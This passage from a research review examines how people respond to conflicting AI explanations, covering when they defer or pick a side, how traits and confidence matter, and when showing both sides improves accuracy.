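Cognitive conflict can mean disagreement between advisers or conflict within the reader, and either can occur without the other. Advisers can disagree without causing inner conflict, for instance if the reader knows the answer and finds one of the explanations absurd. A single explanation can cause inner conflict if it contradicts something the reader believes. When people lose confidence after an AI panel splits, the split shows that the advisers disagreed, but not that the people felt inner conflict.

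In *Is It Best to Have It All*, Chang (2014) interviewed 11 people who had received conflicting expert advice about professional decisions. No earlier research had explicitly examined how such decision makers felt. The interviewees described both positive and negative emotions. Chang also distinguishes healthy from unhealthy conflicting advice, comparing them on factors such as the adviser's intentions, the basis for the advice and the adviser's relationship with the decision maker. People can often ask human experts about these things or infer them from experience, but when two chatbots disagree, they may know only that the answers differ.

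### Which explanations have been tested with AI?

Researchers have shown that people lose confidence after some disagreements within AI panels, and that conflicting AI explanations can lower trust in AI. They know much less about why, because neither Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment nor Lee and Lee's fully isolates the effect of disagreement.

No one seems to have run Smithson's comparison with AIs yet. A direct test would give everyone the same question, then show some people two AIs that contradict each other and others two AIs that both call the evidence inconclusive. If the first group ended up less confident, neither the difficulty of the question nor a lack of support for either answer could easily explain it.

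Researchers also need to test Budescu's model with several AI advisers whose opinions vary by degrees. They could use the judge-advisor experiments described in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, in which people estimate a quantity instead of choosing an answer. Researchers have already extended this method from human advice to AI advice. How much people revise their estimates after receiving advice shows how much they trust the adviser, but researchers would also have to ask how sure people are of the revised estimates.

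Inner conflict has the least evidence. Tsuchiya and Baba recommend methods that follow people's thinking as they decide, and mention earlier studies of conformity that used eye-tracking and response speed. With AI panels, eye movements might show whether people keep going back and forth between two explanations or stop reading them. Both groups could report the same low confidence, but only the first group's eye movements would suggest inner conflict.

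## Why do some people stay undecided while others pick a side?

Two people can read the same pair of conflicting explanations, and one can settle on an answer while the other stays undecided. Much depends on whether they find a tie-breaker, which is anything that favors one answer over the other, and on how good it has to be before they will act on it. Experiments with AI have revealed a fair amount about tie-breakers, but most of what psychologists know about refusing to choose comes from research on purchases, gambles and medical treatment that didn't involve AI.

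### Tie-breakers and when they fail

Most people start by comparing the arguments. *Coping with Uncertainty* examines 102 accounts of uncertain decisions, in which people facing competing alternatives mainly weighed the pros and cons of each. Readers need another way to choose when the arguments seem about equally strong, or when they don't want to weigh them.

People can most easily break a tie between AIs by using an answer they already have. When two AIs disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them always agrees with the person's first answer, so the person can keep it and count that AI as support. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, most people who were in the minority of a 3–2 split kept their first answer.

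But people's first answers can be wrong without their knowing it. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 27 people to work out the missing panel in a series of visual patterns. Before seeing any AI advice, participants got 37% of the puzzles right, yet rated their confidence at 3.66 out of 5. Relying on those first answers to settle a disagreement between AIs would usually have led to a wrong answer.

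Following the majority is the next easiest way to choose, but it requires at least three opinions, and it misleads people when several AIs make the same mistake. Readers can always use the order of the explanations. Participants in Xu and colleagues' study tended to anchor on the first of two suggestions. That makes sense if an AI lists its likelier answer first, but not if a website always prints the case for a claim above the case against it.

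Readers may also favor the explanation that reads more smoothly or looks more thorough. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) found that the format of an explanation can matter a great deal. The study analyzed the decisions of 283 people who used a university student's grades, finances and family background to predict whether the student would graduate or drop out. Participants chose an answer, saw an AI's suggestion, and chose again. Some saw no explanation, while others saw how much each detail had contributed to the suggestion, shown as highlighting in the student's data, a bar chart or text.

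When the AI disagreed with participants, the odds that they switched to its answer were about 6.5 times higher with a text explanation than with none, and about 4.9 times higher with a bar chart. Highlighting made no significant difference. These figures are imprecise, and the researchers collected the text and bar-chart data in a later round with a different AI, which may account for some of the gap. Within the text group, participants with no experience of AI switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3% of the time) as when it was right (76.7%).

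Explanations can also make people surer without making them more accurate. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment, accuracy rose to 49.8% when participants saw the AI's answer and was about the same, 48.8%, after they saw its explanation. Their confidence barely changed after the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 after the explanation. A reader who sees only one fluent explanation may therefore settle on its answer for poor reasons. When two explanations are equally fluent, the reader can't use fluency to choose between them.

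Some AI systems report a confidence level with each answer. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, suggest that this level acts as a "tiebreaker" for people who already know that an AI is fairly accurate. When 288 people judged loan applications with different kinds of AI help, high AI confidence made them rely on the AI more. Confidence levels can't settle a disagreement between two AIs that report the same level, and they mislead people if an AI often reports high confidence in wrong answers.

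A visible error is a better tie-breaker because it concerns the quality of the argument. Readers in the fact-checking study used such errors when they found them, but how easily people find them depends on the task. Cohen and colleagues ran two further experiments in which the AI was wrong on four questions out of ten. Participants who read explanations written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers to visual puzzles. Participants who read explanations written by ChatGPT-5 corrected 47.5% of its wrong answers to logic questions from the American law school admission test. Those who saw only ChatGPT-5's answers to the logic questions corrected 27.5%, so the explanations seem to have helped participants spot mistakes.

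Readers can check each step of a verbal argument against the wording of the question, which is harder to do with a description of shapes. But the two experiments used different people and different AIs, so the type of task may not fully explain the gap. Finding a real error in one explanation is also weaker evidence for the other than it seems, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion and the opposing explanation may contain an error that the reader missed.

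The best way to choose between conflicting explanations is to find a fact that the reader can check. For example, anyone with a list of baseball managers by wins can find out in seconds whether Joe Torre ranks third or fifth. Facts are less help when two explanations agree on them but disagree about what they mean. A reader can't look up, for instance, whether a person's age or job is the better clue to their income.

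A newcomer to a subject may have none of these tie-breakers. Someone with no legal training might ask two chatbots whether an email they sent last week was a binding acceptance of a contract. One says yes and the other says no, and each cites a plausible principle with equal confidence. The person had no view beforehand, and the answers are evenly split. They can't tell which principle is misapplied, and looking up the law would only help if they could interpret it. They could ask a third chatbot, which would produce a majority but might repeat one of the others' mistakes. Otherwise, they can guess, put off the decision or ask a lawyer.

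### Why people don't simply guess

Someone who thinks two answers are equally likely loses no accuracy by tossing a coin, but the toss doesn't give them a reason for their choice. In *Reason-based choice*, Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) propose that people look for reasons, and even construct them, to resolve a conflict and to justify their choice to themselves and others. On this view, a person who can't find a reason will be tempted to put off choosing.

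Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir tested this idea in *Choice under Conflict* (1992). In one experiment, described in Shafir's *Context, conflict, weights, and identities* (2003), people could choose one of two gambles or pay a dollar to add a third at random from a list they had already seen. Everyone's pair included a 65% chance of winning $15. For some people, the other gamble was a 30% chance of winning $35, which is riskier but pays more. For others, it was a 65% chance of winning $14, which is plainly worse. In this experiment and a similar one about student apartments, people asked for another option 64% of the time when the choice was hard and 40% when it was easy.

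Standard decision theory predicts no such increase. The gambles were worth $9.75, $10.50 and $9.10 on average, so the best gamble in the hard pair was at least as good as the best in the easy pair. People who wanted the most valuable gamble therefore had no more reason to keep looking when the choice was hard than when it was easy.

In another experiment, 80 students earned $1.50 for filling in a questionnaire and could trade it for a prize worth just over $2. When the only prize was a metal pen, 25% kept the money. When a pair of plastic pens was also on offer, 53% kept it. *The Nature of Choice Sets and Their Effect on Decision Making* (Roller, 2011) describes a similar result with CD players. When a shop had a popular Sony player on sale for $99, 66% of people said they would buy it and 34% said they would wait. When the shop also had a better Aiwa player on sale for $169, 27% chose each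 player and 46% said they would wait.

Later research has cast doubt on whether the effects in these famous experiments are repeatable. *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* reports 40 replications, some exact and some with variations, involving 26,703 participants in total. It concludes that researchers have yet to show a robust link between conflict and putting off a choice. Tversky and Shafir's percentages are therefore weak evidence that conflicting AI explanations would make people postpone a verdict.

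The importance of a decision may matter more than the conflict. The same earlier research suggested that people put off choices between options of similar appeal, but *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (2015) reports that, across seven experiments, people postponed important decisions more than unimportant ones, whether or not the options were hard to choose between. They did so even when waiting cost them money and had no material benefit. Importance made no difference in one case, a choice where one option was clearly better. Someone may therefore hesitate between two conflicting explanations of a lump in their neck but readily guess which of two explanations about Neptune's moons is right.

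Some people may postpone a decision simply because they run out of time, even if they don't dislike guessing or fear a mistake. The psychologist Sudeep Bhatia told Medical Xpress (2016) that many findings about postponed choices follow from a model in which people put off a choice if they haven't made it by a certain time. If two arguments are evenly matched, a person may not come to favor either one strongly enough before then.

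Bhatia also gave an example of how people can break a tie for a poor reason. Someone can't decide between seven-day cruises to Alaska and the Caribbean that cost the same. Then they learn of a six-day Caribbean cruise at the same price. Most people in this position choose the seven-day Caribbean cruise because it clearly beats the six-day one, even though they have learned nothing about whether it beats Alaska.

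### Stress, regret and blame

Irving Janis and Leon Mann argued in 1977 that a difficult decision is itself stressful. In their conflict theory, people worry about what they could lose by choosing badly and how a bad choice would affect their self-esteem. How they cope depends on whether they see a serious risk, whether they hope to find a good solution, and whether they think they have time to look for one. Janis and Mann described five coping patterns. The last column of the table gives a hypothetical example of each, in someone who gets conflicting advice from chatbots about whether to stop taking a medicine.

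| Pattern | When it occurs | What the person might do |
|---|---|---|
| Unconflicted adherence | They see no serious risk in carrying on | Keep taking it without much thought |
| Unconflicted change | They see a risk in carrying on but none in changing | Stop taking it without much thought |
| Defensive avoidance | They see risks either way and have no hope of a good solution | Put off deciding, or leave it to someone else |
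| Hypervigilance | They have hope but think time is short | Grab one of the answers to end the stress |
| Vigilance | They have hope and enough time | Look for more information and compare the arguments |

The theory helps explain why the same conflict can leave one person undecided and lead another to choose hastily. *Coping with serious threat*, which applies the theory to people's views on the nuclear arms race, stresses the role of hope, since people who don't believe they can make a good decision become more likely to avoid it. Hypervigilant people instead choose hastily, in what *Decision-Making and the Alternative Five Factor Personality Model* describes as a frantic attempt to escape the dilemma. On a forced-choice form, their answer would look the same as one that a vigilant person had reached after an hour's reading.

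Some evidence suggests that the time people have to decide affects how they handle AI advice. *What's the Difference?* cites an experiment in which participants had either 10 or 25 seconds to make each decision. Those with 25 seconds disagreed more often with the AI's incorrect predictions. Participants had only one AI, though, and could not put off the decision.

Defensive avoidance includes procrastination, "buck-passing" (leaving decisions to other people), and rationalization, in which a person talks up one option until it seems the obvious choice. Psychologists measure the first two with questionnaires based on the theory. Someone who rationalizes will report a firm verdict even though they reached it to escape a conflict. Asking a third chatbot could be vigilance or buck-passing, depending on whether the person plans to examine its argument or just do what it says.

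Fear of regret and blame can lead people to do nothing. *A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral* (Berens and Funke, 2020) reviews research on omission bias, a preference for leaving things alone when acting is risky. A person whose chatbots disagree about a medicine may keep taking it because any harm would seem less like their own doing. They appear to have sided with one of the chatbots even though they have avoided a decision.

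Of two equally unsure people, one can find it harder to choose. An indifferent person sees little reason to favor either answer, while an ambivalent person feels strongly drawn to both. Both people may give each answer a 50% chance of being right, but the ambivalent person probably finds it harder to guess, because either choice means rejecting something they found convincing. Choices between two bad options are usually harder still. Berens and Funke note that people find them more unpleasant than choices between two good options, and often avoid them under stress.

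### Do these findings apply to questions of fact?

Most of this research is about what people want or do. Someone choosing between two pens can't be wrong in the way that someone judging a factual claim can, and this affects how the findings apply to AI explanations.

Tversky and Shafir's results looked irrational because students learned nothing new about the first pen from the extra one. Under the standard rule, adding options shouldn't make a person more likely to put off choosing, but Shafir points out that this applies only if the added options provide no new information. A second AI's explanation nearly always provides some. Unlike the students, someone who was ready to believe the first chatbot but hesitates after hearing from the second may be responding sensibly to evidence.

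Someone offered two pens can turn down both, which isn't possible when the options are "true" and "false". Berens and Funke distinguish putting off a choice from refusing all the options. In their example, someone deciding between two gym courses can think about it for another week or take neither. Readers of two conflicting explanations can reject both only if a third answer is possible. If one chatbot says that a painting dates from 1640 and another says 1660, both may be wrong.

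Importance and fear of regret probably matter for factual questions when a decision depends on the answer. Whether an email was a binding acceptance is a question of law, but the person who sent it also has to decide whether to pay. Crowdworkers in AI experiments have much less at stake. They typically earn a few dollars, never meet the people they make predictions about, and have to answer every question to finish. They have little reason to hesitate, so the experiments may understate how often people put off decisions in their own lives.

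### How clinicians respond

Doctors have to act even when the evidence conflicts, and some avoid comparing options that seem tied. Shafir describes a survey that he and Donald Redelmeier published in 1995, in which neurologists and neurosurgeons chose which patient should have an operation first. When the choice was between a woman in her early fifties and a man in his seventies, 38% chose the man. When there was also a second woman, very similar to the first, 58% chose him. Putting either woman ahead of the other was hard to justify, and choosing the man meant doctors didn't have to.

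In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) asked 25 physicians to think aloud while planning treatment for four intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For three of the four patients, each physician could consult an AI display that showed unusual features of the case, the predicted risks of different treatments, what other clinicians had done for similar patients, or a recommendation. The AI's information sometimes conflicted with the patient's record, the physician's own plan, or the practice of other doctors, but no physician saw a conflict between two AIs.

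Some physicians settled a conflict by looking for more facts. One AI display showed a warning that a patient had a history of heart valve disease, a reason to be careful with fluids, but the latest heart scan in the patient's notes had found none. Four of the five physicians who saw the warning searched for further signs and concluded that the disease had resolved and that the patient could take more fluids. None of the six physicians without an AI display for this patient gave more than a liter.

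Others relied on what their peers had done. For another patient, many physicians were torn between giving fluids and giving drugs to raise blood pressure. All those who saw that most clinicians had not given the drugs chose fluids. On four occasions, physicians dropped their own plan after learning that hardly anyone else had tried it. Common practice is a useful tie-breaker if other doctors knew something relevant, but they may just share a habit.

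When the display showed no meaningful difference between treatments, the decision could be easier. One physician found that clinicians had treated similar patients in many different ways and concluded, "You've just got to, like, choose one and go with it." If several treatments are equally good, nobody can blame a doctor for choosing any of them. Readers of two explanations about Neptune can't reassure themselves this way, because they know one answer is wrong.

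Physicians could also give a small amount of fluid and see how the patient responded, rather than guess or wait. A clinician the researchers interviewed in a hospital explained that "response to treatment is diagnostic information." Sivaraman and colleagues found that clinicians often ordered such trials instead of saying they were unsure. A treatment record would show that the doctor had acted, even though the doctor had not yet reached a conclusion.

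### Confidence and knowledge

People who begin with a firm opinion are harder to sway. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment, each extra point of initial confidence on a 1-to-5 scale cut the odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. If people with a confidence of 3 adopted the AI's answer half the time, those at 4 would adopt it about 37% of the time, and those at 5 about 25%.

The result comes from an exploratory analysis of 27 people, and the conflict was between the participant and one AI rather than between two AIs. It suggests that when two AIs conflict, a confident person might dismiss whichever one disagrees with them, while a person with no opinion would have to judge between the two. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found a similar pattern when 16 people received AI suggestions without explanations. Those who were more confident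 in their decisions accepted fewer suggestions, with a strong correlation of −0.67. But a correlation can't show whether confidence led people to reject the suggestions or rejecting them made people more confident.

Confidence helps people resolve a conflict correctly only if it reflects what they know. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) points out that people accept or reject contradictory advice partly based on their own confidence, which may be miscalibrated. The paper adds that resolving a contradiction takes effort, which is a drawback of using AI advice. Confident people avoid this effort, whether or not they are right.

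Spending longer on a first answer may also make people more committed to it. Spillner and colleagues found that participants who had taken longer over their first choice were less likely to switch when the AI disagreed. They suggest that these participants had become attached to a choice they had thought about in detail. But a slow first choice can also be a sign of doubt, since the same participants also spent longer considering the AI's advice. Participants didn't rate their confidence after each choice, so it is hard to know which of those who kept their answer believed it more firmly.

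Knowledge of a subject should help people find tie-breakers. A physician in Sivaraman and colleagues' study was surprised by an AI prediction that a patient would do best without fluids or blood-pressure drugs. The physician then realized that a sedative might be causing the patient's low blood pressure, which would explain the prediction, and gave some fluids, planning to stop if the patient improved. A layperson would have had no way to resolve the same surprise.

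Experiments with non-experts have not shown such a benefit. In Spillner and colleagues' data, participants' ratings of their own knowledge were not significantly related to how often they switched. But no participant reported a job that would make them an expert in student support, so the range of knowledge was probably narrow.

Familiarity with AI made a clearer difference. When a text explanation supported a wrong suggestion, participants with AI experience abandoned their right answer 36.9% of the time, about half as often as those without it. But they also switched less often when the AI was right (51.1% of the time, compared with 76.7% for those without experience). They were more skeptical in general and somewhat better at telling good advice from bad. A skeptic who receives two conflicting explanations might dismiss both and keep their first answer, or have nothing left to rely on.

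### Need for cognition, need for closure and indecisiveness

Psychologists use the term "need for cognition" for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. People with a high need for cognition might read both explanations closely and find the flaw in one, or they might find more merit in each and become less sure. Research on single AIs hasn't settled which is more likely.

In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) reanalyzed data from 242 people who had judged loan or job applications in two earlier experiments. They looked at cases where the AI's prediction was wrong and its stated confidence was low. Some participants saw how each detail of the application had affected the prediction, and others saw a summary of the AI's general rules. The detailed explanation reduced copying of the AI's mistake from roughly 28% to 11% among people with a low need for cognition,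 but increased it from 17% to about 24% among people with a high need for cognition.

This would mean that detailed explanations help less reflective people resist a doubtful AI and persuade more reflective people to follow it. But the analysis covers only 133 decisions, and the interaction was barely significant. The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the paper's statistical model, which implies that about 60% to 80% of people copied the AI's mistakes in the job task. The model shows the same reversal, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

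One of those two experiments was the loan study with 288 people. In their original analysis of it, Cau and Spano found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort between people with a high and a low need for cognition. They also describe an earlier experiment in which people made music playlists with AI recommendations. Explanations made people with a low need for cognition more confident in their playlists and people with a high need less confident. A follow-up found no effect of need for cognition on how people perceived the explanations, perhaps because the explanations were always visible, whereas participants in the first experiment had to ask for them.

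Need for closure is a desire to reach an answer quickly. People with a strong need for closure search for less information and look for fewer contradictions. When AI explanations conflict, they would presumably settle early, perhaps on the first one they read. People with little need for closure are more willing to leave a question open, and Berens and Funke expected them to put off more decisions. No study appears to have tested either prediction with conflicting AI explanations.

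General indecisiveness, a chronic difficulty with decisions that leads people to put them off, is the trait most closely related to staying undecided. In Berens and Funke's study, 312 people read eight descriptions of everyday student decisions and could choose an option, put off the choice or refuse both options in each. People who were more indecisive put off more choices, though time pressure had the strongest influence and the difficulty of the choice also mattered. Indecisiveness did not predict how often people refused both options. That depended only on the situation, mainly on how attractive the options were.

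According to earlier research that Berens and Funke review, indecisive people collect more information and need to feel more confident before they choose. Suppose two readers of the Neptune paragraphs both think there is a 65% chance that the claim is true, but one needs to be 60% sure to give a verdict and the other needs to be 80% sure. Only the first would pick a side, but a forced-choice experiment would record the same answer and confidence for both.

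Andrea Patalano and Steven Wengrovitz found, in research cited by Berens and Funke, that indecisive people adapted less than others to circumstances such as increased risk. Indecisive people don't put off every decision more than others do, but they might therefore hesitate as long over a trivial disagreement between chatbots as over a serious one, or fail to slow down when it matters.

### People who barely read the explanations

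Some people pick a side easily because they never notice that the explanations conflict. Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the incorrect option in one of their AI explanations. Of the participants who were shown it, 87% did not follow it, though all had passed an ordinary attention check. In 44.8% of cases overall, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice.

The hidden test understates how much people would read during a conflict. It appeared in the easiest case, where everyone's first answer was correct and the AI agreed with it, so participants had little reason to read on. When the AI disagreed with them, they took nearly twice as long to make their second choice.

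Participants who skimmed were not careless about the task. Those who made their final choice in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took more than 20 seconds, probably because the quick decisions were on easier cases. A glance at an AI's suggestion is often enough when it is the only one. If two AIs give opposite verdicts in large type, a glance shows that they disagree but not why. If the verdicts appear only within two long paragraphs, someone who reads just the first may be sure of its answer without knowing there was another side.

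Skimming could also hide indecision in experimental results. If many participants barely read the explanations, their confidence would stay steady, and the average would understate how much conflict affects people who read both.

### Which traits researchers have tested

Very few of these differences between people have been the subject of experiments with conflicting AI explanations. The table lists the closest tests.

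| Characteristic | Closest test | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Initial confidence | AI debates, and one AI against the person's own answer | Accuracy and switching |
| Prior opinions | AI debates about COVID-19 | Accuracy, switching and confidence |
| Subject knowledge, as rated by the person | One AI | Switching |
| Familiarity with AI | One AI | Switching |
| Attention to explanations | One AI | Reading time and a hidden instruction |
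| Need for cognition | One AI | Accuracy, reliance and mental effort |
| Need for closure | No AI | Avoidance of everyday decisions |
| General indecisiveness | No AI | Avoidance of everyday decisions |

The debates show that initial confidence and prior opinions can affect whether people change their answers, but everyone had to give a verdict, so no one could stay undecided. Need for closure and general indecisiveness are the two traits that should matter most for indecision, but they have the least evidence from research on AI.

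No study appears to have compared people who picked a side after reading conflicting AI explanations with people who stayed undecided. Parrish and colleagues came closest by letting judges abstain after reading opposing arguments written by people, but the 16 judges were too few and too similar to show what kind of person abstains.

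## Is low confidence the right response?

Low confidence is a good response to conflicting explanations when people mainly doubt the wrong answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a similar definition of good reliance, in which people should be able to tell right AI advice from wrong advice and act on the difference. If people doubt both equally, they avoid some mistakes but make others. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is right and how serious each kind of mistake is.

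### The case for doubt

A single explanation can persuade people whether or not its conclusion is true. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that explanations had seemed to help mainly in experiments where the AI was more accurate than the people using it. Those people could have improved just by agreeing with it more often. In their own experiments, the 1,626 participants were about as good as the AI at deciding whether beer and book reviews were positive and at answering logic questions from the American law school admission test.

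Seeing the AI's answer and its stated confidence made people more accurate than either they or the AI were alone. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve accuracy, which on the beer reviews was 89% without an explanation and 88% with one. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. The book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes for themselves.

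Newer evidence on language models shows a similar pattern. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional AI called Theta, whose explanations came from ChatGPT. The table shows the results for responses without links to sources.

| | Theta right, no explanation | Theta right, explanation | Theta wrong, no explanation | Theta wrong, explanation |
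|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy | 67.2% | 78.2% | 21.8% | 17.2% |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 4.92 | 5.47 |
| Would ask a follow-up question | 71.4% | 28.2% | 65.3% | 27.6% |

Accuracy was so low when Theta was wrong partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot. The best argument for doubt is in the last row, which shows that explanations more than halved the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question, even when the answer was wrong and another question might have exposed the error.

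Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, looked at why explanations might have this effect. They asked 200 people whether used cars were worth more than $15,000, and showed about half of them how each feature of a car had affected the AI's estimate. People who found the AI more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome. People with either of these attitudes were more likely to switch from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. These are correlations, though, and seeing the explanations was only weakly related to such switches (a correlation of about 0.1).

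A conflicting explanation can interrupt this process, and the resulting doubt helps most when the conflict is a sign of error. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of its 12 explanations for right answers did. One gave Brazil's share of South America's population as more than two-thirds, but gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. The contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. But Theta's answers to all three were wrong, so people who doubted it because of the contradictions did not reject any right answers.

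### When an AI states its confidence

An AI's confidence would help people judge when to doubt it, if that confidence matched its accuracy. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested what happens when it doesn't in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and a simulated AI that was right on ten of them. After choosing an answer, participants saw the AI's answer, labelled as highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could then change their own. The label was appropriate on eight puzzles, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. It was reversed on seven, and the AI was moderately confident on the other five.

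Advice with appropriate confidence labels raised accuracy by 20 percentage points, while advice with misleading labels raised it by 2. People were more likely to give up a right answer when the AI was wrong but reported high confidence. When the AI was right but reported low confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer rejected its advice more often than they accepted it. Everyone saw the same puzzles with the same labels, so differences between the puzzles may explain some of the gap in accuracy gains.

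Participants seem to have responded more to the AI's stated confidence than to whether that confidence was justified. On a four-point scale for usefulness, they rated highly confident advice 2.48 and slightly confident advice 1.87. The difference between advice with appropriate confidence labels (2.21) and advice with misleading ones (2.09) was much smaller. Stated confidence is therefore a risky way to choose between two chatbots that disagree.

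### When people see a conflict and ignore it

Visible disagreement does not always make people more careful. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether sellers' prices were reasonable. GPT-5.1 judged each car once from photographs, once from a list of specifications, and once from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the other two.

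The researchers selected the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the partial verdicts agreed. People therefore had no reason to trust the combined verdict more when the partial verdicts agreed, but they did.

| Partial verdicts | Followed a right combined verdict: partial verdicts hidden | Shown | Overruled a wrong combined verdict: partial verdicts hidden | Shown |
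|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 70.8% | 80.0% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed | 68.8% | 69.4% | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Seeing the partial verdicts agree made people follow the combined verdict more often, including when it was wrong, but seeing them disagree had almost no effect. Many participants may have treated the combined verdict as resolving the disagreement, since it was the AI's overall conclusion. Nobody had explained to them what a disagreement meant, and the researchers did not record whether they looked at the partial verdicts.

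Participants rated their confidence only at the end of the session, so the disagreements may have worried them without changing their decisions. Even so, the experiment weakens the case for relying on conflict as a warning. It also suggests that agreement among several chatbots may reassure people more than it should.

### What doubt costs

Mishra and colleagues' participants overruled the AI in 30.5% of cases, and in about two-thirds of those the AI had been right. They had some ability to tell good advice from bad, since they overruled roughly 39% of the wrong verdicts and 28% of the right ones. But the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so overruling it caused more than twice as many mistakes as it prevented.

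The same imbalance helps explain why second opinions left accuracy unchanged in the film-review experiment by Lu and colleagues. In the two groups whose second opinions matched the AI's at least half the time, overreliance fell by 0.26 and 0.31 standard deviations, while underreliance rose by 0.14 and 0.17. But the AI was right on three times as many reviews as it got wrong, so the smaller rise in underreliance applied to more reviews. When an AI is usually right, doubt improves accuracy only if people are much more likely to reject its wrong answers than its right ones.

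Doubt also takes time if it leads people to check the claim themselves. In the fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, people who read the Wikipedia passages took about two and a half times as long as people who read one explanation, and were no more accurate. In an hour, readers of explanations would give about 44 right answers and 15 wrong ones, while readers of the passages would give about 17 right and 6 wrong. The extra minute and a half per claim matters little to someone checking one important claim, but it adds up to hours for someone checking several hundred.

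Whether it is safe to reject the AI's advice depends on what a person would do instead. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) discusses this problem for ASHAs, community health workers in India. An ASHA who rejects a right answer can still rely on her training, supervisors and peers, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose. Too much doubt is usually the safer mistake for her. Doubt would be more dangerous for someone with nobody else to ask, or if the right answer was to take the patient to a hospital immediately.

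### The break-even point

Si and colleagues' results make it possible to estimate when two-sided explanations are worth the loss of a usually correct verdict. Let p be the share of claims that the AI's single explanation gets right. Weighting readers' accuracy on those claims by p, and their accuracy on the rest by 1 − p, gives their expected overall accuracy:

one explanation: 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p)

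two-sided explanation: 0.73p + 0.56(1 − p)

Two-sided explanations lower people's accuracy by 14 percentage points on claims the AI gets right and raise it by 21 points on claims the AI gets wrong. If p is the share of claims the AI gets right, the two effects cancel when 0.14p = 0.21(1 − p), which gives p = 0.60. People should therefore do better with two-sided explanations than with a single explanation only if the AI is right less than 60% of the time.

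ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, so the single explanation leads to higher accuracy, about 76% against 69%. (Si and colleagues measured 74% rather than 76%, which would fit if ChatGPT was right on only 75% of the claims those 16 people happened to see.) ChatGPT was that accurate because its prompt included Wikipedia passages. Without them it was right only 59.5% of the time, which is almost exactly the break-even point.

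The calculation assumes that readers' four accuracies would stay the same if the AI became more or less accurate, but people who noticed an AI making many mistakes would probably believe it less. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious. Because the study required readers to choose an answer, a lucky guess counts as much as a well-founded answer, and readers get no credit for wanting to look something up. Two-sided explanations might do better if readers who felt torn could check the facts or decline to answer.

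The 60% figure is also imprecise because each group had only 16 people. Moving the gain and the loss by one standard error each, in opposite directions, gives a break-even range of about 40% to 76%.

### When the AI is more accurate

The case for two-sided explanations gets weaker as AI improves, unless its remaining mistakes are especially harmful. Suppose accepting a wrong verdict does k times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Two-sided explanations then do less harm overall if 0.21(1 − p)k is greater than 0.14p. The last column of the table shows the value of k at which the two kinds of explanation do equal harm.

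| AI is right | Accuracy with one explanation | Accuracy with a two-sided explanation | Break-even value of k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66% | 66% | 1 |
| 78% | 76% | 69% | 2.4 |
| 90% | 82% | 71% | 6 |
| 95% | 84% | 72% | 13 |
| 99% | 86% | 73% | 66 |

If an AI is right 95% of the time, showing both sides of every question does more good than harm only if wrongly believing the AI is at least 13 times as bad as wrongly doubting it. That could be true for a question about a drug dose, if doubting the AI means calling a pharmacist, but it is unlikely for a question about how many moons Neptune has.

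Rare mistakes may also be harder to spot. Matschak and colleagues' model was right about car prices 98% of the time in testing, and its errors were difficult to detect. To study how people respond to bad advice, the researchers altered some of the data to provoke clearer errors, until the AI was wrong half the time. Experiments like this one may make an accurate AI's mistakes look easier to catch than they are. If a two-sided explanation gained only 10 points on such mistakes instead of 21, the break-even value of k for an AI with 95% accuracy would double to about 27.

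Better AI could also shift the balance the other way. If it made a stronger case for the true side, readers of two-sided explanations would lose less when the AI was right. If that loss fell from 14 points to 5 and the gain stayed at 21, the break-even value would drop to about 4.5. The experiments so far don't show which change would be larger with current models.

Bansal and colleagues tried a compromise, showing both sides only when the AI was unsure. In each set of 50 reviews, they highlighted evidence for both verdicts on the 25 where the AI was least confident, and evidence for only the AI's verdict on the rest. People agreed with the AI less often on the uncertain reviews, as the researchers had hoped, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The AI was still right on 18 of the 25 uncertain reviews, so people had to work out which of its verdicts to reject. The AI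 was also wrong on one of the other 25, where people saw no evidence for the other side.

### Trust, confidence and action

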